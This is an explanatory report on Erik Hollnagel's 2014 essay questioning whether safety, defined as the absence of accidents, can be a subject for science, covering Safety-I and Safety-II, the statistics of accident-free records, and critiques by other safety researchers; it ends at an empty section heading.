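# Erik Hollnagel's essay "Is safety a subject for science?" (2014)

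## The question the essay asks and where it came from

Erik Hollnagel's *Is safety a subject for science?* is an essay on the theory of safety, published in *Safety Science* in August 2014 (volume 67, pages 21–24). Hollnagel asks whether researchers can study safety scientifically when they define it as the absence of accidents. He answers that this usual definition describes what happens when safety is absent, and that the concept makes sense only if it is defined by what happens when safety is present. He concludes that safety scientists should study situations in which nothing goes wrong.

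That advice differs from the usual approach of the field, which developed around the study of accidents. The Norwegian safety researcher Torgeir Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes its history as a sequence of ages in which researchers looked for the causes of accidents first in technology, then in human factors, and later in organisations and their safety cultures. Disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and Piper Alpha brought in sociologists and organisation theorists, who often began by asking why a particular plant, spacecraft or platform had failed. High reliability organisation (HRO) researchers were an exception, since they study organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, that run hazardous operations with very few accidents.

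Hollnagel came to the question from the study of human error. The essay cites a 2001 keynote he gave with René Amalberti, subtitled "whatever happened to 'human error'?". He also co-founded resilience engineering, the school of safety research that studies how organisations adjust to keep working under changing conditions. He was a professor at the University of Southern Denmark when he wrote the essay.

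### A special issue on foundations

The essay is part of a special issue on the foundations of safety science, edited by the safety researchers Jean-Christophe Le Coze, Kenneth Pettersen and Teemu Reiman. A separate paper, *Addressing the foundations of safety science*, explains why such work seemed necessary. Safety researchers share no single standard for doing research. Their views on what safety is and which measures are necessary to control risk depend on philosophical and methodological commitments that often go unexamined. The paper attributes this neglect to positivism, meaning the belief that science and philosophy can stay clearly separate. It challenges that belief by quoting the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that there is "no such thing as philosophy-free science".

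Hollnagel's reference list fits this programme. It includes the standard works on accidents, such as Herbert Heinrich's 1929 paper on major injuries, Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and James Reason's book on organisational accidents. It also includes Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions, John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* and a short introduction to the philosophy of reality, which are unusual references for a paper in a safety journal.

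The call for papers asked contributors to keep ontology (what there is to study) apart from epistemology (how we can know about it). In *On the ontology of safety*, Haavik (2014) took the request literally. He compared HRO research and resilience engineering with Perrow's normal accident theory, according to which accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to the others. Haavik concluded that all three approaches share an ontology in which people and technology together make up the thing under study. The differences arose later, when other people adopted and applied the results of the original studies.

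In *What is safety science?* (2014), Terje Aven tried to define the field both as a discipline and as a process that generates knowledge, and argued that it needs a broader view of uncertainty. Andrew Hopkins asked where the field's boundaries lie and criticised its best-known theories, including resilience engineering. Andrew Hale, who helped found the safety science group at Delft University of Technology, also contributed.

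Three years later, Hale and two other founders of the Delft group looked back on the debate in *Safety science, a founding fathers' retrospection* (Stoop, de Kroes and Hale, 2017). They described the issue as a discussion among social, behavioural and organisational scientists of what seemed to be an identity crisis. The contributors had noticed a tension between the scientific and the societal relevance of safety, which raised doubts about whether safety science was valid as a science. The founders replied with the principles on which they had started the group in 1978: work across disciplines, focus on solving problems, and take a systems approach. People who organise a field around practical problems can do a lot of useful work without agreeing on what safety is, but Hollnagel asks whether they can also call that work the study of safety.

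### From the science to its subject

Hollnagel asks whether safety itself is a proper subject for scientific investigation or for a scientific discipline. He says at the start that he will not discuss whether safety science is "a proper science – whatever that means".

The distinction matters because the two questions need different evidence. Deciding whether a field is a science means examining its methods, to see whether its members test their hypotheses, measure reliably and build on one another's results. Deciding whether safety is a subject for science means examining safety itself, to see whether there is anything there for those methods to study. A research group could pass the first test and fail the second if, for example, its members counted accidents carefully, published sound statistics and learned a good deal about accidents but nothing about safety.

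The essay's keywords indicate where Hollnagel thinks the difficulty lies. They include "non-event" (something that does not happen), "epiphenomenon" (a by-product of other processes that has no causal effect of its own) and "social construct" (something that exists because people agree to treat it as existing, such as money). If safety is any of these, it is less straightforward to study than a disease or a chemical reaction.

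*Small business success*, a later article on hazards in small firms, reports that Hollnagel stated in a 2013 text that "safety science is the study of safety" and then doubted the statement because safety has no material basis. The article dismisses the doubt on the ground that safety risks arise from hazards. A reader who thinks the object of safety science is obvious might reply in the same way. Hazards such as loose cables and solvent fumes are real, but this reply changes the subject from safety to hazards. Hollnagel could accept it and still ask what a safe workplace has apart from a shortage of harm.

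### The definitions Hollnagel opposes

Hollnagel is criticising a view that people actually hold. In a set of lecture slides, *Safety-I and Safety-II*, Hollnagel (2013) collected the definitions that official bodies use.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The phrase depends on a chain of further definitions:

- A hazard is a potential for harm.
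- Risk is an estimate of how probable a hazard-related incident or exposure is and how severe the resulting harm could be.
- A risk is acceptable when its probability and severity are "as low as reasonably practicable" in the setting.
- Risk has reached that level when anyone who wanted to lower it further would have to spend resources out of proportion to the reduction.

An organisation that applies this definition therefore estimates a risk and compares it with a limit that depends partly on cost. Hollnagel paraphrases the result as "freedom from unaffordable harm".

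The estimate can be badly wrong. Hollnagel's slides include the Boeing 787, which the US aviation regulator grounded in January 2013 after several batteries were damaged or caught fire. Boeing had put the probability of a battery failure at 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Two batteries failed in the first 52,000 flight hours, a rate of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 400 times the estimate.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines safety as a state in which an organisation has reduced the risk of harm to people or property to "an acceptable level" and keeps it there by "a continuing process of hazard identification and risk management". Safety is again measured as a level of risk, as in the ANSI definition, but ICAO's definition also includes the work of managing that risk. An airline would therefore have to show both that its risk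 is low and that it keeps looking for hazards.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines safety as "freedom from accidental injury" and as "avoiding injuries or harm to patients" from care that should help them. Neither definition includes an estimate or an acceptable level. A hospital that follows them counts the patients its care has injured.

A risk estimate concerns the future while a count of injuries concerns the past, and an organisation can do well on one and badly on the other. Both numbers rise as things get worse, and the organisation counts as safe when the number is low. None of the definitions mentions anything that a safe airline or hospital does more of than an unsafe one, except for ICAO's reference to managing risk, which is also a search for what could go wrong.

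Hollnagel reproduces the accident pyramid that Frank Bird drew in 1974 from 1,753,498 reported accidents. For each serious or disabling injury, Bird found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 events with no visible injury or damage. Including the less serious events gives investigators far more cases to study than serious injuries alone would, but all of them are still adverse outcomes, a term that covers accidents, injuries, losses and near misses. The pyramid leaves out work in which nothing went wrong.

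The observation predates the 2014 essay. Hollnagel (2017) credits Reason with having written in 2000 that safety is "defined and measured more by its absence than by its presence". Hollnagel (2010) also said in his slides that people measure the level of safety by the absence of negative outcomes, and gave the example of a European industrial safety programme that aimed for 25% fewer accidents by 2020. Reason had noted a paradox in how people talk about safety. In the essay, Hollnagel turns it into the question of whether a science of safety has a subject.

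### Safety-I and Safety-II

In other texts of the same period, Hollnagel named both the conventional view and his alternative. The conventional view, Safety-I, defines safety as the condition in which as few things as possible go wrong. A manager who holds it waits for adverse outcomes, or tries to foresee them, and then removes or weakens their causes. Hollnagel's example of the method is root cause analysis, in which investigators reason backwards from an accident to its cause.

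Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. A white paper for health care by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), made this definition a slogan. It advises replacing the aim that "as few things as possible go wrong" with the aim that "as many things as possible go right", as quoted in *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019).

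Suppose that an organisation carries out *N* activities, of which *F* go wrong and *S* go right, so that *N* = *S* + *F*. If *N* is fixed, every failure that managers prevent is one more success, so the two definitions rank organisations with the same *N* in the same order. If *N* can change, the two definitions can rank organisations differently.

Hollnagel later illustrated this with an invented dialogue in *Safer Systems* (2021). An industrialist wants fewer accidents, or none. An academic replies that the easy solution is to tell the staff to do nothing. The industrialist objects that production has to go on, and the academic points out that the problem was therefore never just avoiding accidents. A closed factory satisfies Safety-I perfectly because it has no failures, but it also has no successes.

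The second difference, which the arithmetic leaves out, is that Safety-II refers to an ability, which a record alone can't establish. A ferry company could have a faultless year, with *F* at zero, because the weather was mild. To find out whether its crews could have coped with a storm, someone would have to examine how they work, including the adjustments they make when they are short of time, staff or information. Hollnagel calls these adjustments performance variability.

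Safety-I is Hollnagel's label for other people's work, and, as Haavik notes in his 2021 article, hardly anyone uses it except Safety-II's supporters. So far, only they have taken part in the debate between the two views. An engineer who applies the ANSI definition does not claim to belong to a school called Safety-I and might not recognise Hollnagel's description of it. The definitions adopted by ANSI, ICAO and AHRQ are better evidence of the conventional view than the label is.

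The terms Safety-I and Safety-II appeared in print shortly before the essay, in Hollnagel's "A tale of two safeties" (2013), published in the journal *Nuclear Safety and Simulation*. The introduction to that issue, *Resilience Engineering* (2013), gives the practical motive. Organisations had put considerable effort into safety measures and safety culture, but some were still failing to stay safe, which raised the question of whether safety management had the right focus. Hollnagel's book *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) discusses the same ideas at length and includes advice for managers.

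The essay comes between the two. It cites "A tale of two safeties" and carries a 2013 copyright, although the printed issue dates from August 2014. Neither label appears in its abstract, highlights or keywords, which are framed in terms of the absence and presence of safety. This report bases its account of the essay's question, thesis and recommendation on those parts and the reference list. It reconstructs the steps between them from Hollnagel's other texts of the time, chiefly the 2013 slides and the 2014 book. The reconstructed steps are the argument about counting non-events, the comparison of failures with successes, and the account of how people adjust their work.

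## Why safety defined by absence is hard to study

Hollnagel's case against the usual definition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People define safety as the absence of adverse outcomes.
2. Nobody can observe or measure an absence.
3. Researchers therefore study accidents, which they can observe, and an accident is a case in which safety was missing.
4. The field of safety science therefore studies the opposite of its subject.

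In their white paper for health care, Hollnagel and colleagues qualify the first premise, writing that most people equate safety either with having no accidents or incidents, or with keeping risk to an acceptable level. These are different, since a drunk driver who gets home has had no accident but took a risk that few people would accept, and an aircraft can crash on a flight whose risk was very low. The argument is strongest against outcome-based definitions such as AHRQ's. ANSI and ICAO define safety by risk, so under their definitions an accident does not prove that safety was missing.

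Hollnagel says in his 2013 slides that if safety is a non-event, nobody can observe or measure it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Health Care*, makes the same point by comparing the sum of accidents, which is easy to calculate, with the sum of "non-accidents". He asks whether anyone can count how many times something does not happen.

The third premise follows from defining safety as the absence of injuries and losses. An observer then sees only the injuries and losses, which show where safety was lacking. Hollnagel (2015), in *Perceiving What Cannot Be Seen*, asks how anyone can improve safety by studying situations where it is absent. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, disputes the premise, saying that Safety-I does not resemble what safety engineers do.

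The step to the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because people can learn about a thing from cases where it is missing. Physicians learned what citrus fruit does for the body from sailors who had scurvy, but they needed to compare those who ate oranges and lemons and recovered with others who did not. An investigator who finds that a crew skipped a checklist before a crash likewise needs to know how often crews skip it on flights that land safely. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science* (2014), similarly argues that an official inquiry's recommendations for preventing other accidents do not follow directly from the causes of one accident, and need argument or evidence from outside the case. Accidents alone are therefore a poor basis for a science of safety, but they are still evidence about it.

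Hollnagel also asks why people who want safety to increase use a measure that decreases. A decreasing measure can work, as when doctors follow a patient's recovery by a falling temperature, but an accident count can't show changes in safety while it stays at zero. A factory with no accidents last year or this year may have become safer or more dangerous in between.

### Non-events

The idea of safety as a non-event comes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called reliability a "dynamic non-event" in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987). Other writers extended the phrase to safety. Reliability is dynamic because people keep problems under control by compensating for one change with another. Weick argued that nobody notices this because people can seldom tell how many errors they have avoided, and because a constant outcome gives them nothing to pay attention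 to.

An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging may turn one of them a few degrees. The aircraft then pass at a safe distance, the passengers notice nothing, and no accident statistic changes. In his 2014 book, Hollnagel called Weick's definition of safety as a dynamic non-event clever, but objected that it leaves the problem of "how to count or even notice or detect a non-event". He proposed redefining safety as a dynamic event, meaning activity that goes well.

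Haavik and colleagues point out that in Weick's phrase "dynamic non-event", "dynamic" describes the work and "non-event" describes its outcome. The collision that did not happen left no trace, but the controller's instruction is on the radio recording. They also ask to whom such work is invisible. Managers and equipment designers may know little about it, while the people who do it know it very well. Sociologists have studied it for decades as "articulation work", the work of getting things back on track after something unexpected.

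Haavik later concluded that whether safety is visible depends on how researchers study it rather than on its nature. If so, the keyword "non-event" rules out less research than it seems to. Researchers can't study a collision that didn't happen, but they can study what the controller did, provided that they have a way to describe the work and some reason to think it made the difference. The second condition is harder to meet because the two aircraft might have missed each other anyway.

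### Epiphenomena

The biologist Thomas Huxley's example of an epiphenomenon was the whistle of a steam locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work but does not drive it. If safety is also an epiphenomenon, it results from how people design, maintain and operate things, but it doesn't explain anything itself. An explanation of why a plant had no accidents would then have to describe the valves, the staffing and the way operators responded to alarms, because "it was safe" would be an empty explanation.

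If so, researchers could not look for laws in which safety is a cause, and managers could not adjust safety directly. Researchers could still study the processes that produce safety, just as materials scientists study brittleness by examining the structure of glass. The keyword therefore counts more against treating safety as an independent force than against studying it.

People's beliefs about safety do have effects. For example, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in *Safe Design* (2006) that some drivers went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes. An engineer who improved the brakes without allowing for this would overestimate the benefit.

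### Social constructs and "human error"

Two works in the essay's reference list relate to the third keyword, and they use the idea of construction differently. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle describes facts that depend on agreement with the formula "X counts as Y in context C." For example, a piece of paper counts as money in a country whose people accept it.

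Official safety partly fits the formula, because a design counts as safe under a regulator's rules when its estimated risk falls below a limit. The Boeing 787 lost its permission to fly in a day, although its batteries were the same as the day before. People decide how much risk to accept, but the resulting harm, such as the 787's battery fires, doesn't depend on their agreement.

The other work, Gene Rochlin's *Safe operation as a social construct* (1999), argues that safety in high-reliability organisations (HROs) lies less in avoiding mistakes or risks than in how people interact and communicate to keep things safe. This is a claim about how people produce safety, and it does not imply that safety is a matter of convention. A flight's safety could depend on what the pilot and controller say to each other, even though their agreeing that it is safe would not make it safe.

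Safety can be studied scientifically in either sense of the term. Economists study money, which depends on agreement, and Searle held that people can have objective knowledge of such facts. But the methods would differ. Researchers who took safety to be a convention would study how regulators and companies negotiate limits, while those who followed Rochlin would observe crews at work. In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), Aven lists "risk is a social construct" among the common ideas he argues against.

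Hollnagel had already questioned another basic category of the field, "human error", in a 2001 keynote with Amalberti. Its main title, "The Emperor's New Clothes", suggests that the category might be empty. His 2013 slides show why someone might think so. Workers take shortcuts to save time, and nobody notices when the work goes well. When it goes badly, others blame them for violating procedures. If observers apply the label "human error" only after they know the outcome, it expresses their judgment of an action rather than identifying a distinct kind of action.

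Investigators commonly hold people responsible for 80–90% of failures, and in the slides Hollnagel asks whether people are also responsible for 80–90% of successes. Doubts about "human error" as a category have lasted. *State of science*, in which Walker, Salmon and colleagues review 60 years of theories and methods, reports that researchers have questioned how much the approach helps them understand accidents.

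"Error" and "safety" both describe work by how it ended. Without the label, an error is still a particular action at a known time, such as a missed step, but a year without accidents consists of thousands of actions, and nothing in the record shows which of them mattered.

### How much an accident-free record can prove

The premise that nobody can measure an absence can be tested statistically. The calculation below is an illustration and not part of Hollnagel's argument.

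Suppose that an organisation carries out *n* operations, each with the same probability *p* of an accident, and that the operations are independent. The probability that none of them ends in an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a statistician sets this probability equal to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

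The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no accidents would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the accident rate.

After 10,000 operations without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3 in 10,000. This is a measurement, since it excludes a rate of 1 in 1,000 with good confidence, but it is a very weak one for an airline. At that rate, an airline with 100 flights a day would have about eleven accidents a year. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million accident-free flights, or about 82 years for an airline with 1,000 flights a day.

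The difficulty depends on how rare the accident is. Hollnagel's 2013 slides give rates for three kinds of harm, and the last column applies the 3/*n* rule to those rates.

| Adverse outcome | Rate in Hollnagel's slides | Clean record needed to support that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from care, per hospital admission | 1 in 10 | About 30 admissions |
| Core damage, per reactor year | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 reactor years |
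| Fatal accident, per commercial flight | 1 in 7,000,000 | 21 million flights |

A hospital ward could collect its evidence in weeks, but the operators of 400 reactors would need 150 years. Over that time they would replace the equipment and the staff, so the early data would no longer describe the same plants. Dependence between operations adds to the difficulty. Ten thousand flights by one type of aircraft share a design, and if the design has a flaw that appears only in severe cold, flights in mild weather provide almost no evidence about it.

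Hollnagel is therefore right that an accident-free record is poor evidence in the industries that worry most about accidents. Such a record also doesn't show why there were no accidents, because the bound is the same whether the crews were skilful or lucky. But the second premise is not true in general. Anyone who can count the opportunities for an accident can count the times when no accident happened. Hollnagel's slides include such counts for Belgium, where trains stopped at a red signal about 13 million times in 2012 and went through one 130 times.

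Opportunities for failure are not always easy to count. Each red signal is a clear occasion when a driver either stops or doesn't, but there is no comparable list of the mistakes a nurse could have made on a night shift, which is Weick's point about reliability. Hollnagel says that the number of such occasions is mostly unknown and that people usually disregard it. That is a fair criticism of record-keeping, and better records would partly address it.

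A few failures can provide better evidence about whether a very low estimated failure rate is correct than thousands of hours without one. If the Boeing 787's batteries had worked perfectly for the first 52,000 flight hours, the upper bound on their failure rate would have been about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is nearly 580 times Boeing's estimate of 10⁻⁷, so a perfect record could not have confirmed the estimate. The two failures that occurred in that time were enough to discredit it, because the chance of two or more at the estimated rate was about 1 in 74,000.

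An absence can also be strong evidence when people had reason to expect something to happen. Hollnagel's slides quote the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does nothing in the night. Holmes finds this curious because a dog would normally bark at a stranger. An uneventful flight is weaker evidence because almost everyone expects a flight to be uneventful, even on a bad airline.

### Safety as a matter of risk and uncertainty

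In *What is safety science?*, Aven also starts from safety as the absence of accidents. His broader view of uncertainty is reflected in a 2009 definition by him and Ortwin Renn, which Haavik quotes. They define risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, with respect to something that people value. Traditional definitions multiply a probability by a consequence, but this one leaves out probability, so it also covers cases in which nobody has a sound number. Aven (2023) reports in *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk* that uncertainty is a main component of risk in several recent frameworks.

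This approach avoids part of Hollnagel's argument. If an activity is safe when its risk is acceptably low, its safety is a present condition rather than a future non-event. Engineers can assess a new reactor before it runs by testing its components and using what they know about how those components fail. An accident no longer shows by definition that safety was missing, so investigators who study one are gathering evidence about risk rather than studying the opposite of safety.

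Aven's approach leaves other parts of the problem unsolved. Low risk is still the lack of something bad, and the approach does not describe what a safe organisation does. The 3/*n* rule still limits how well anyone can check a very low estimate against experience. Uncertainty also depends on what a particular person knows. An engineer who discovers a crack in a pressure vessel is less uncertain than before, but the vessel is no safer until someone repairs it. Aven's approach does give safety science a subject, but that subject lies partly in the plant and partly in what people know about it.

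Hansson finds that safety is not the opposite of risk if risk has its usual meaning in probabilistic risk analysis. That method requires probabilities, which engineers often lack. Tests of a material may show how it usually behaves but include too few extreme cases to show how often it will break under an unusual load. Engineers therefore apply safety factors. With a factor of 2, a bridge should carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The margin protects against heavier loads and weaker materials than expected. It also protects against unknown ways of failing and mistakes in the engineers' theory, which no calculation based on that theory can include.

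Hansson's main example is an imaginary ship whose builder has a convincing plan to make it unsinkable. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The *Titanic*, which people also believed to be unsinkable, carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

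The example counts against the narrow, numerical form of the risk-based definition, since the lifeboats make the ship safer although the calculated risk barely changes. It also weakens Hollnagel's second premise. A lifeboat's purpose still refers to harm, because it is there to prevent deaths, but the boat itself is present and an inspector can count it before the ship leaves port. Checking whether the crew could launch the boats at night on a listing deck is harder, because the inspector would have to watch them try.

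## Studying work that goes well

Hollnagel proposes in his slides that safety is a dynamic event. On this view, safety happens each time a flight lands or a patient goes home well, and researchers can observe it. An accident is then a non-event, because the activity did not succeed.

People could already count landings before Hollnagel redefined safety, and Haavik and colleagues remark that he is doing little more here than playing with words. His definition is useful only with a theory of why work goes well. His theory is that people succeed by adjusting what they do to the situation, and that the same adjustments sometimes make them fail. He therefore wants researchers to observe how workers adjust, and managers to use the findings to support those workers.

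### One source of success and failure

Hollnagel contrasts this theory with what he calls the hypothesis of different causes, which holds that work goes right when people and equipment function as designed and goes wrong when a part breaks or a person makes an error. A light bulb fits the hypothesis because it either works or doesn't. *From Safety I to Safety II White Paper* (2022), a version of the argument for air traffic management, traces this two-state view to the 1960s to 1980s, when systems were simpler and had to deliver less. It rejects the view for air traffic control, where everyday performance (ordinary work as people actually do it) has to be flexible.

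Performance also varies because instructions can't cover every situation, so people adjust what they do. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough. Occasionally several of them combine unexpectedly, which Hollnagel calls resonance, and cause an accident.

Hollnagel's slides give an example of a small adjustment with a large effect. An approach controller at Frankfurt who uses the standard wording needs about 4.7 seconds to name the radar unit, confirm that it has identified the aircraft, clear the aircraft for a route and approve high speed. A controller in a hurry may give only a local greeting, the call sign, the route and the words "high speed", which takes about 3 seconds. At peak times the airport has 50 arrivals an hour, each with about 14 transmissions, or about 700 in all. Without counting the pilots' readbacks, these would fill 55 minutes of every hour at 4.7 seconds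 each, compared with 35 minutes at 3 seconds each.

The shortcut keeps traffic moving, but it leaves out the word that shows the aircraft is cleared. A pilot new to Frankfurt might one day mistake a clearance for a plan. If an incident followed, investigators would list the shortcut among its causes, although controllers had used it all week without harm.

In *Conditions for Learning*, an article for the aviation magazine *HindSight*, Hollnagel acknowledges that his reasoning assumes "there are no special causes of failures". This is too strong as a general rule, because a cracked turbine blade is a special cause, and Hollnagel's own slides accept that some accidents come from broken components. The assumption is more plausible for work that consists mostly of people coordinating with one another. But if success and failure share a source, accidents are also evidence about normal adjustments,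 which doesn't favour his proposal. The main reason to study success is then that there is so much more of it.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is what designers, managers and regulators believe happens or should happen, while work as done is what actually happens. One reason they differ is that workers are given so many instructions. Hollnagel (2017) gives the example of emergency surgery on a broken hip, which involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies, more than a surgical team could realistically consult before operating.

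Some of the difference is useful work that nobody asked for. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, describe a secretary who kept a personal checklist for surgical patients on anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. Although managing these drugs was not formally the secretary's responsibility, when a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary phoned the physicians to ask whether they had intended it. A manager who knew only the official division of tasks would not know about this check, so the hospital would lose it without noticing if the secretary left.

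People may also find it hard to describe the work they do. Hollnagel explains this by quoting the psychologist William James, who wrote that habit "diminishes the conscious attention with which our acts are performed". Most drivers stop at a red light, though Hollnagel points out that very few do it in the same way. A driver who has stopped at the same light for years probably couldn't say when they began braking. Researchers therefore have to watch people work as well as interview them.

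They also need to know what to watch for, and Hollnagel admits that the field lacks terms for things that go right. His slides offer a start by sorting adjustments by purpose. People adjust to avoid harm, as the secretary did. They adjust to keep something in reserve, as when a nurse prepares equipment that a patient may need later. They also adjust to compensate for conditions that would otherwise stop the work, such as a radio frequency with too little room for the standard wording.

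The purpose of an adjustment matters to anyone who wants to support it. A manager at Frankfurt who learned of the shortened instruction could enforce the full version, but at peak times the full instructions would barely fit into the hour. It might be better to introduce a standard wording that is nearly as short but keeps the word for clearance.

Hollnagel argues in *Conditions for Learning* that everyday work is a better basis for learning than accidents. It offers far more occasions to learn, and these resemble one another more than serious accidents do. An organisation can also check quickly whether it has learned anything, because it doesn't have to wait for another accident. The last claim is weaker than it sounds. A hospital can see within a week that its nurses have changed how they label syringes, but not whether fewer patients will get the wrong drug if such errors were already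 rare.

### The figures from Frankfurt and Belgium

Hollnagel's slides show the Belgian red-signal counts alongside figures from Frankfurt Airport for movements (take-offs and landings). A separation infringement occurs when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and a runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

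| Activity | Occasions | Adverse outcome | Number | Rate | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements at Frankfurt, 2011 | 490,007 | Separation infringement | 10 | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9980% |
| Movements at Frankfurt, 2011 | 490,007 | Runway incursion | 11 | 2.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9978% |
| Red signals for Belgian trains, 2012 | About 13 million | Signal passed | 130 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9990% |
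| Red signals for Belgian trains, 2012 | About 13 million | Accident | 1 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.999992% |

Trains in Belgium passed red signals 130 times, and about a third of these cases were serious. Hollnagel complains that people try to understand those 130 cases but not the 13 million that went well.

Counting the 13 million is worthwhile, because without that number nobody could tell whether 130 is a lot. But once the railway has both numbers, the success rate adds nothing. If success means only that the train did not pass the signal, then

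success rate = 1 − failure rate,

and anyone who knows one side of the equation knows the other. The success rate is also the less convenient of the two. If Frankfurt halved its separation infringements from 10 to 5, the failure rate would fall by half, while the success rate would rise from 99.9980% to 99.9990%.

Counting the successes doesn't make the estimate more precise either. With 10 infringements in a year, the 95% interval for the underlying yearly number runs from about 5 to 18, and calling the other 489,997 movements successes doesn't narrow it. Similarly, when a record shows no failures in *n* operations, the 3/*n* bound stays the same if those operations are described as successes.

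Researchers can learn something new from the successes only if they record more than the absence of failure. For the Belgian trains, they might record each train's speed at the warning signal, when the driver began to brake and how far from the red signal the train stopped. Two lines with the same number of passed red signals could differ greatly in how many trains stopped only a few metres before one.

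### What counts as success

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020), in *Variability*, raise this difficulty as an objection to Safety-II. They observe that people usually know what counts as a failure but rarely define success, except as the lack of failure. A car that won't start has failed, but it is less clear whether a car is working properly when it runs on a small spare wheel or when the driver has to keep correcting the steering. Ale and colleagues conclude that if Safety-II's supporters define success as the absence of failure, Safety-II "in essence reverts" to Safety-I.

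The equation shows why that conclusion is correct. Haavik lists a broader version among several objections, without taking sides. In that version, Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once anyone sets boundaries for success. This doesn't follow, because a boundary can separate good work from lucky work as well as from failure.

A guide by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF on learning from successful operations says that nobody asks "why did we not have a blowout today?", a blowout being an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well. It defines safety as a situation in which the hazards that could cause an accident are absent or under control, for instance because barriers and adequate margins are in place.

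On this definition, the activities that did not fail (*S*) are either ones in which people had the hazards under control (*C*) or ones in which they did not but no harm followed (*L*). The total is *N* = *C* + *L* + *F*, so the share *C*/*N* can no longer be calculated from the failure rate *F*/*N* alone. Suppose two drilling rigs each complete 1,000 shifts without a blowout, but one crew had every barrier working on 990 shifts and the other on only 700. The rigs have the same failure rate, but their success rates are 99% and 70%.

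In *A Day When (Almost) Nothing Happened*, the air traffic controller Tom Laursen (2022) gives a real example of the lucky group. Early in his career he forgot about one aircraft and told another to climb through its level. He still doesn't know how they missed each other, and he never reported it because he feared the consequences. Both flights would count as successes in a tally of safe arrivals.

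Hollnagel's definition of work that goes well doesn't exclude such flights. In *Conditions for Learning* he writes that things go well when their outcomes are acceptable to the organisation and its customers, whether or not the work followed the rules. This is a sensible reply to managers who equate safety with compliance. But it judges work by its outcome, and Hollnagel criticised the label "human error" for doing the same.

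Defining success as control over hazards requires a list of hazards, and people learn about many of them from accidents. Haavik and colleagues, who are sympathetic to resilience engineering, similarly argue that researchers can hardly say what going right means without some notion of what can go wrong. Safety-II therefore keeps much of Safety-I's knowledge, but it can still use a different measure. An inspector can check barriers and margins on a day when no accident happens, and the result can be good or bad.

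An organization can also succeed against one hazard while failing against another. Haavik and colleagues note that senior managers were on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to celebrate its record on occupational accidents just before the blowout that destroyed it. They also cite a study by Hale, a co-author, which found that the Dutch railways protected passengers very well but track workers badly. A single count of things that went right would have hidden both problems.

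Ale and colleagues add that the answer depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. After an airliner crashed at Faro in Portugal in 1992, killing more than 50 people, the airport reopened within 24 hours and only a few flights had to divert. If the system is only the airport, it recovered well. Ale and colleagues argue that Safety-II therefore tends to shift risk onto people outside the chosen system. Analysts can avoid this by including passengers, workers and neighbours from the start, but a definition that mentions only the organisation and its customers makes it easy to leave some of them out.

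### Methods for describing ordinary work

Safety researchers can use the sociology of work to describe work that goes well, as Haavik and colleagues recommend. Sociologists and anthropologists have studied ordinary work in London Underground control rooms, among airline ground staff and on flight decks, and have shown how people depart from written procedures to get the job done. Few safety researchers have made much use of these studies.

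Hollnagel wrote that people can count the things that go right if they make the effort. Haavik replies in his 2021 article that they also need methods for describing work. The sociology of work has such methods, although he warns that its vocabulary does not always carry over into safety science.

Describing work doesn't by itself show which practices keep people safe. Researchers also have to compare cases, and critics of Safety-II have done some of the research that its supporters recommend. Ale and colleagues use the term "denominator problem" for the need to compare people who have accidents with people who don't. In a Dutch project on occupational risk, researchers surveyed workers extensively about whether they followed the rules and why they sometimes didn't, and used the answers to decide which departures from the rules to address first. Ale and colleagues report that such information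 is very difficult to collect.

They see more promise in automatic records. Railways and chemical plants already log normal operation in detail, and a model built from those logs would show how ordinary variations combine, without anyone having to list the failures in advance. In their conference paper *AI/ML for Exploring Future Variability Scenarios in Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, Jader Trierveiler, Woltjer and Sell (2025) took up the related idea of using machine learning to explore future variability on Safety-II principles.

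But records from good days alone would not be enough. Ale and colleagues point to the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977. Diverting aircraft to a small airfield, pairing pilots of very different experience, relying on controllers with limited English and taking off in poor visibility were all routine at the time. Anyone watching one of these practices on an ordinary day would have seen it succeed and could have taken it for intelligent coping, but together the practices contributed to the disaster.

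### What researchers have done with the idea

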